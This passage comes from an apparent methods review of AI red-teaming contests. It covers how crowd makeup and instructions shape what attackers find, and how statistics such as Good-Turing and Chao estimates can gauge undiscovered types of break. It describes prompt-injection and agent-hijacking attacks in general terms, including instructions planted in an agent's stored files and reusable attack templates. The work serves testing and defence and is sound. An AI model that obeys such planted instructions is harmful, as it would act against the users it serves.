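These results suggest that different people find different harms, but the organisers changed both the participants and the tasks, adding themed challenges on stereotypes and on prompts in native languages. Some of the new material may have come from those themes, and the first crowd might have produced more of it if the organisers had asked.

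Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *Going PLACES*, collecting 26,139 examples from 524 people at universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two regions of India. Their interface was modelled on Adversarial Nibbler's. Violence and sexual content appeared everywhere, but each region also had its own clusters, such as religion in India. Some participants reported violations of local customs or religious norms that did not fit existing lists of harms.

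The universities recruited and paid students for this project rather than holding an open contest. The students attended workshops on AI safety and were encouraged to draw on their own surroundings and experiences. Every month the researchers also pointed out examples of novel and repetitive prompts. The collection is nearly nine times as large as the Adversarial Nibbler set it was compared with, and the larger size would itself add variety. However, Rastogi and colleagues conclude that local participation added more variety than extra prompts alone would have.

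Organisers who want to cover the concerns of more communities have good reason to recruit from those communities and to ask for local knowledge. To learn which matters more, they could give a local crowd and a general crowd the same instructions and compare equal-sized samples from each.

### How instructions limit what people can find

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* argues that the design of a red-teaming exercise largely determines its coverage. The paper reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. Their instructions differed along 13 dimensions, including length, how specifically they named a risk, and whether they contained examples or defined harm.

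The researchers then tested some of these differences in a simulation. They took five sets of instructions from exercises with human participants and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. A language model wrote 100 attacks from each version, and the researchers ran each one against five target models. This produced 22,500 simulated attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results.

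| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Names the risk broadly / more narrowly / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The kind of harm named in the instructions affected the odds of success nearly as much as the target model did. Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the model. Those factors would raise a success rate of 17% to about 20% and 21%, respectively.

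These attackers were models, and people may respond to instructions differently, for example by getting bored, ignoring them or noticing something nobody asked about. The experiment also measured success rates, not coverage. An instruction could raise the success rate but reduce coverage by leading every attacker to the same easy technique. Including examples makes this an obvious risk, since attackers may imitate them. The results for examples and definitions are also less certain because the researchers did not vary these features independently, and the five original instructions differed in other ways.

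The claim about coverage rests more on logic than on the simulation. An exercise can't show that a harm is absent if its instructions never led anyone to look for it. For example, after Generative Red Team 2 restricted submissions to English, its results could no longer show how the model handled attacks that switched between languages.

An organiser could measure how instructions affect participants by randomly assigning different versions and comparing how many behaviours and techniques each group tries. Participants given examples might achieve more breaks but use fewer techniques than those given a broad request.

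### What organisers can answer

Feffer and colleagues argue that claims about red-teaming are often too vague to evaluate. When a company says only that outsiders "red-teamed" its model, readers don't know which risks the testers examined, how hard they tried or what they left out. Feffer and colleagues warn that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them. They propose a list of questions for organisers and recommend that reports identify important risks that the testers knowingly left untested.

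A well-documented contest can answer many of these questions. The table paraphrases some of them and uses the Arena as an example.

| Question | What the Arena's published account provides |
|---|---|
| What exactly was tested? | 13 named models, with suppliers' additional safety filters switched off at the organisers' request |
| What could the attacker do? | Control one piece of text, after seeing the conversation so far and the action to aim for |
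| What counted as success? | For 32 of the 41 behaviours, both the harmful action and a passing score for the agent's reply |
| Can the results be reproduced? | Partly: the organisers reran 2,679 breaks, and some failed the second time on the same model |
| What was left out? | Attacks that develop over several turns, among others |
| Who took part, and what might they have missed? | The number of participants, but not their languages or backgrounds |

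The Arena is therefore far from the vague exercises that Feffer and colleagues criticise, but its setup limits what its results mean. The organisers had the additional filters switched off, so a break shows a weakness in the model but may not work against the product that customers use. The contest also can't measure how often those filters fail.

Organisers could easily learn more about participants by asking them at sign-up which languages they speak and what fields they know. They could make the answers optional and publish only totals. If 400 people took part and only three spoke Swahili, readers would know to conclude little from an absence of Swahili attacks.

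For each combination of model and behaviour, the organiser could also publish the number of attempts, participants and breaks. Readers could then distinguish a behaviour that 80 people had attacked 2,000 times without success from one that only two people had tried. These figures would not reveal any working attacks, so the usual security reason for withholding results would not apply.

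## Estimating what the crowd has not found

An organiser who has sorted a contest's breaks into types still doesn't know how many types nobody found. Ecologists have the same problem when they survey a forest, because some species are too rare to turn up. They estimate the number of unseen species from the number they saw only once or twice. The arithmetic is easy, but contests violate several of the method's assumptions, often in ways that make the crowd's search look more complete than it was.

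### Discovery curves

A discovery curve plots the number of types of break found so far against the number of attempts. It rises only with the first break of each type, so it can flatten while breaks continue at a steady rate. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena's organisers instead plotted running totals of breaks, which rise with every break.

*AutoRedClaw*, whose automated attacker works through a grid of 108 combinations of risk and strategy, plots both kinds of curve. Some of its attacks try to plant harmful instructions in an agent's stored files, and others start with the instructions already there. Successes of both kinds rose steadily as the system generated more attacks. Coverage rose quickly at first, and by the 500 mark the two kinds had filled more than 65 and more than 95 of the 108 cells. The second curve then had to flatten, because at most 12 cells were left. (The paper's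 text counts 500 successful attacks, but its graph counts generated ones. The graph is more plausible for the planting attacks, since only about 300 of those, at most, had succeeded after 1,500 samples.)

A curve that reaches 108 shows that the grid is full, but other kinds of attack may exist outside it. AutoRedClaw also steers its generator towards neglected cells, because without guidance the generator tended to repeat a few familiar combinations. A crowd has no such steering unless the prizes provide it, so its curve would probably rise more slowly.

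The shape of a discovery curve also depends on the order of the breaks. Ecologists remove this effect by shuffling the records many times and averaging the curves, a method called rarefaction. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare automated attackers. Each attacker's successful attacks were labelled from a list of 397 strategies and shuffled 80 times. After equal numbers of successes, an attacker trained for variety had used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many strategies as a strong attacker trained only to succeed. Organisers could compare two contests in the same way. They should also keep the unshuffled curve, because only it can show whether a new wave brought new types.

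### The chance that the next break is new

Suppose a contest ends with 500 breaks of 27 types. Six types appeared once, three appeared twice, and the other 18 appeared more often. Statisticians write the number of breaks as n, the number of types as S, and the numbers of types seen once and twice as f1 and f2.

The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next break will be of a new type:

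f1/n = 6/500 = 1.2%

This works because a break whose type doesn't appear among the other 499 would have been a discovery had it come last. That is true of six of the 500 breaks, the ones whose type appeared once.

The result is also an estimate of the slope of the discovery curve at the end of the contest. At 1.2%, the organiser can expect one new type in about 83 further breaks. If 3.2% of attempts succeed, as in the Arena, those breaks would take about 2,600 more attempts, which the organiser can weigh against the cost of extending the contest.

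The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only six types. Treating six as a random count gives a rough 95% range of 0.4% to 2.6%. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same formula to software testing and describes the result as a conservative upper bound. The estimate is conservative only on average. In the paper's simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the average estimate was 29.3% and the true average was 27.7%, but the estimate reached or exceeded the true value in only 53% of samples. An organiser with a single contest therefore can't treat 1.2% as an upper bound.

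A developer who checks the estimate every day and stops testing when it looks low will tend to stop on a day when it is low by luck. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed an upper bound that remains valid however often a developer checks it. They tested it on records of coding-agent sessions, whose failures they had sorted into 538 categories. Even with sessions drawn at random, they needed an average of 3,045 to establish that the next one had less than a 10% chance of containing a new kind of failure.

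### How many types are missing

The Chao1 estimate, named after the statistician Anne Chao, gives the total number of types, including those nobody found:

S + f1²/(2·f2) = 27 + 36/6 = 33

The crowd in the example has therefore missed about six types. The formula comes from a simple case. Suppose there are N rare types, and each turns up λ times on average in a contest of this size. If the breaks are random draws, the expected numbers of types are:

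- never seen: N·e^(−λ)
- seen once: N·λ·e^(−λ)
- seen twice: N·λ²·e^(−λ)/2

The estimated number of types never seen is the square of the number seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice. In the example, λ is 1, so of about 16 rare types, about six would be seen once, three twice and six never.

If some types are much rarer than others, the crowd will have missed more types than the formula suggests. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies these methods to machine learning systems in use, therefore describes Chao's estimator as a lower bound. The estimate is also sensitive to small counts. If only one type had appeared twice, rather than three types, the estimate would be 45 types instead of 33. Reporting the result as "at least 33" would be misleading, because the bound holds for expected counts and chance can push a single estimate above the true number.

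Software testers already use species estimates. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of machine-generated inputs to try to make it fail, and Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats this as a search for species. According to Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, Böhme uses f1/n to estimate the risk that a fuzzing campaign has missed a bug and to decide when to stop. They argue that f1/n means something different when the sample comes from beta testers, because it then reflects how people use the software rather than how a machine generates inputs.

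A contest's sample reflects how participants attack under a particular set of rules. In the example, the six missing types together would make up about 1.2% of further breaks, or 0.2% each. For ordinary software users, a rare defect usually matters less than a common one because few people will encounter it. But an attacker may search for it, so a type that would make up 0.2% of contest breaks could still be the most dangerous.

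### Where contests break the assumptions

Both estimates treat breaks as independent draws from an unchanging pool, but breaks are not independent when participants reuse a template. Suppose that three of the six types seen once had been found by participants who each reused their attack ten more times. There would be 530 breaks but only three types seen once, so the estimated chance of a new type would fall to about 0.6% and the Chao1 total to 28.5. The search would look nearly finished even though nobody had explored further. Copying other people's attacks, as in Tensor Trust, has the same effect.

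Prizes change which types of break people look for. If a contest pays a flat fee per break, f1/n may be low only because participants have stopped looking for new types, since old ones pay better. The estimate applies to the next break under the same rules, so a change in the prizes could quickly make it wrong.

Li and colleagues can correct for differences between testing and real use, but only if the tester knows how much more often each kind of task came up in testing than in real use. A contest organiser rarely knows how much more often participants use role-play than real attackers do. Reweighting the log also can't recover an attack that the rules excluded, because the log contains no examples of it.

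Models and behaviours may also change partway through a challenge. The guarantee that Li and colleagues prove requires that the chance of an unseen failure never rises during testing, but a new wave can raise it. An organiser could make a separate estimate for each model and wave, but each would then be based on fewer breaks.

Even when the models stay the same, an easy attack can hide others. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas consider software defects that nobody can reach until developers fix an earlier defect. They argue that the hidden defects can't affect more users than the earlier one, because users must pass the same point to reach them. This reasoning suits people who follow their usual routes through a program. But attackers switch techniques when a developer blocks their favourite, so the fix may lead them to types of attack that they previously had no reason to try.

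The choice of labels can change the estimate even if the attacks stay the same. If the organiser decided that three of the six types seen once were variants of a common technique, the example would have 24 types, three of them seen once, and the Chao1 total would fall from 33 to 25.5. Splitting types has the opposite effect. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that grouping texts by wording leaves paraphrases separate, which inflates the number seen once.

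The Arena's 27 techniques are broad labels, and even emotional manipulation, one of the less common ones, appeared in over 1,000 attempts. If every technique on such a list appears many times, f1 is zero and both formulas imply that nothing is missing.

Judging errors also matter, because an automated judge that fails to recognise an unfamiliar attack removes breaks that would have raised f1. Li and colleagues tested a remedy in which people check some of a model's decisions about whether a session contains a failure. This reduced the human checks to 896 in the test that took 3,045 sessions with perfect labels, but increased the number of sessions to 8,943. That trade might suit a contest with many attempts and few human judges.

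### Counting participants instead of breaks

Counting the participants who found each type, instead of the breaks of that type, removes some of the distortion from reuse. The corresponding estimate, Chao2, has the same form as Chao1 but replaces f1 and f2 with Q1 and Q2, the numbers of types found by exactly one participant and by exactly two.

Suppose that, of the 27 types in the example, ten were each found by only one participant and four by exactly two. Chao2 gives 27 + 100/8, or about 40 types, compared with 33 when counting breaks. The estimates differ because some participants found a type alone and then used it repeatedly.

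The Arena's five "universal" attack templates give a more extreme example. They produced 63, 19, 18, 11 and 6 breaks, so f1 is zero and Chao1 gives a total of five. But four each came from a single participant and the fifth came from nine, so Q1 is 4 and Q2 is 0. When Q2 is zero, *STADS* gives an alternative formula, S + Q1(Q1 − 1)/2, which produces a total of 11. This is only an illustration, because the researchers' selection rule excluded templates with a single break.

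Chao2 treats participants as comparable samples, but the Arena's 50 busiest participants made about 88% of the attempts. A person with 5,000 attempts has had far more chances to find a rare type than a person with five. An organiser could compare only the first 100 attempts of everyone who made that many, but this would ignore their later discoveries. Participants who learned from the same guide, or who secretly share attacks, also provide less independent evidence than the same number of people working separately.

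Neither formula can account for types that this crowd had no realistic chance of finding, such as attacks in a language no participant speaks or attacks the rules exclude.

No published study appears to have applied Good-Turing, Chao1, Chao2 or overlap estimates to data from a red-teaming contest. The nearest examples are Song and colleagues' rarefaction curves, which count strategies already seen, and Li and colleagues' work on coding agents. Li and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Pal and colleagues that applies Good-Turing to AI evaluation. A contest organiser could easily test the formulas by calculating estimates halfway through and comparing them with the number of new types found in the second half, provided that the rules, models and participants stayed much the same.

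### The crowd against an automated attacker

Another way to look for gaps is to give the same targets to a different kind of tester. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran a contest with more than 500 participants and compared them with an automated search. Both tried to hijack AI agents in simulated workplace tasks. The search kept a pool of attacks, had a language model rewrite some of them, and scored the results, using up to 800 queries per scenario.

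At least one participant succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both the crowd and the search attacked, while the search succeeded on 69%. This is strong evidence that the crowd could break things that one run of the search could not, but the comparison favours the crowd. Hundreds of people could try a scenario and only one had to succeed, while the search had a single run and its results varied considerably between runs. If every failure had been bad luck, three independent runs would have raised its success rate to about 97%, but extra runs would have helped much less if some scenarios were too hard for it.

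Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The crowd's advantage therefore came largely from having many different people, which is the usual argument for holding a contest. Nasr and colleagues caution that participants' effort varied across scenarios.

The comparison measures which scenarios each side broke, not how many techniques it used. Participants had little incentive to vary their techniques, because the contest scored shorter attacks higher and paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge. The results also date from 2025, and automated attackers have improved since.

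### Seven hired experts

In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that turns untrusted text into an image before an AI agent reads it. They hired seven experienced red-teamers through a specialist company, for a total of 144 hours and about $20,000. The experts submitted 2,894 attack strategies, of which 386 (13%) worked against at least one model, with or without the defence.

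That comes to about $52 per successful strategy, compared with less than $5 in prize money per break in the Arena. The experts were not necessarily worse value, because each of their strategies counts once however many models it broke, whereas one template can account for dozens of Arena breaks. The Arena figure also leaves out the cost of running the contest. A fair comparison would divide each total cost by the number of distinct techniques found on the same targets, but neither study provides the figures needed to do this.

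The expert study shows what automated attackers added to the experts' work. Zhang and colleagues pooled the experts' attacks with those from two automated methods and replayed them all. The table shows how many pairs of banking task and attacker's goal each set of attacks broke with the defence off.

| Model | Experts alone | Experts and automated attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 of 42 | 41 of 42 |
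| GPT-5.4 mini | 20 of 42 | 35 of 42 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 of 42 | 8 of 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 of 42 | 6 of 42 |

These counts are calculated from published percentages. Zhang and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of results because the pooled results cover 45 combinations. However, the pooled percentages for these four models correspond to whole-number counts only if the total is 42.

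On GPT-5.4 mini, the automated attackers broke 15 combinations that the experts had missed. On GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 they broke none that the experts had missed, but the researchers only replayed automated attacks developed against other models. The results for these two models are therefore poor evidence that experts are better at attacking strong models.

### What overlap can reveal

When two groups search the same targets, the overlap between their findings gives another estimate of what both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations by marking some animals and seeing how many of them turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have used it to estimate the number of faults from the overlap among independent inspectors' findings.

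Suppose a crowd finds 27 types of attack, a team of experts finds 18, and 15 types appear on both lists. The crowd found 15 of the experts' 18 types, or 83%. If it found the same share of all types, the total is about 27/0.83, or 32. The two groups together found 30, so about two types remain undiscovered. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two groups' counts divided by the number of types both found.

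The method underestimates the total when both groups find the same easy types. Suppose there are 40 types, of which 25 are easy enough for both groups to find and 15 are too hard for either. The lists match, so the estimate is 25 × 25/25 = 25, and the organiser concludes that nothing is missing. Two groups that learned from the same public examples could easily produce this result.

The opposite error occurs when the groups avoid each other's types. If an organiser shows the experts the crowd's results and asks for something new, the overlap will be small and the estimate will be far too high. If there is no overlap, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

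A small overlap between two groups' findings may also just mean that neither group searched for long enough. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) describes AI models searching software for security flaws, with two runs per model. Depending on the model, between 35% and 83% of the flaws found in either run were found in both. Different findings therefore don't prove that two groups have different abilities, since the same tester can find different flaws when it repeats a search.

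For GPT-5.4 mini, Zhang and colleagues do not report how many combinations both the experts and the automated attackers broke, which is the one number this method still needs. The experts broke 20 combinations, and the pooled attacks broke 35. If the automated attackers also broke all 20 of the experts' combinations, the estimated number of breakable combinations is 35. If they broke 14 of those 20, the estimate is about 41. With fewer than 14, the estimate would exceed the 42 combinations that exist, a clear sign that the two groups had different strengths.

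To get a usable overlap, an organiser could hire a small team with different backgrounds from the crowd's and give it the same models, behaviours and rules, without showing it the crowd's attacks. The people labelling the attacks should not know which group wrote them, because they might otherwise count one technique as two, a "crowd" version and an "expert" version. Dividing the crowd itself into two random halves would be cheaper, but both halves would tend to miss the same attacks.
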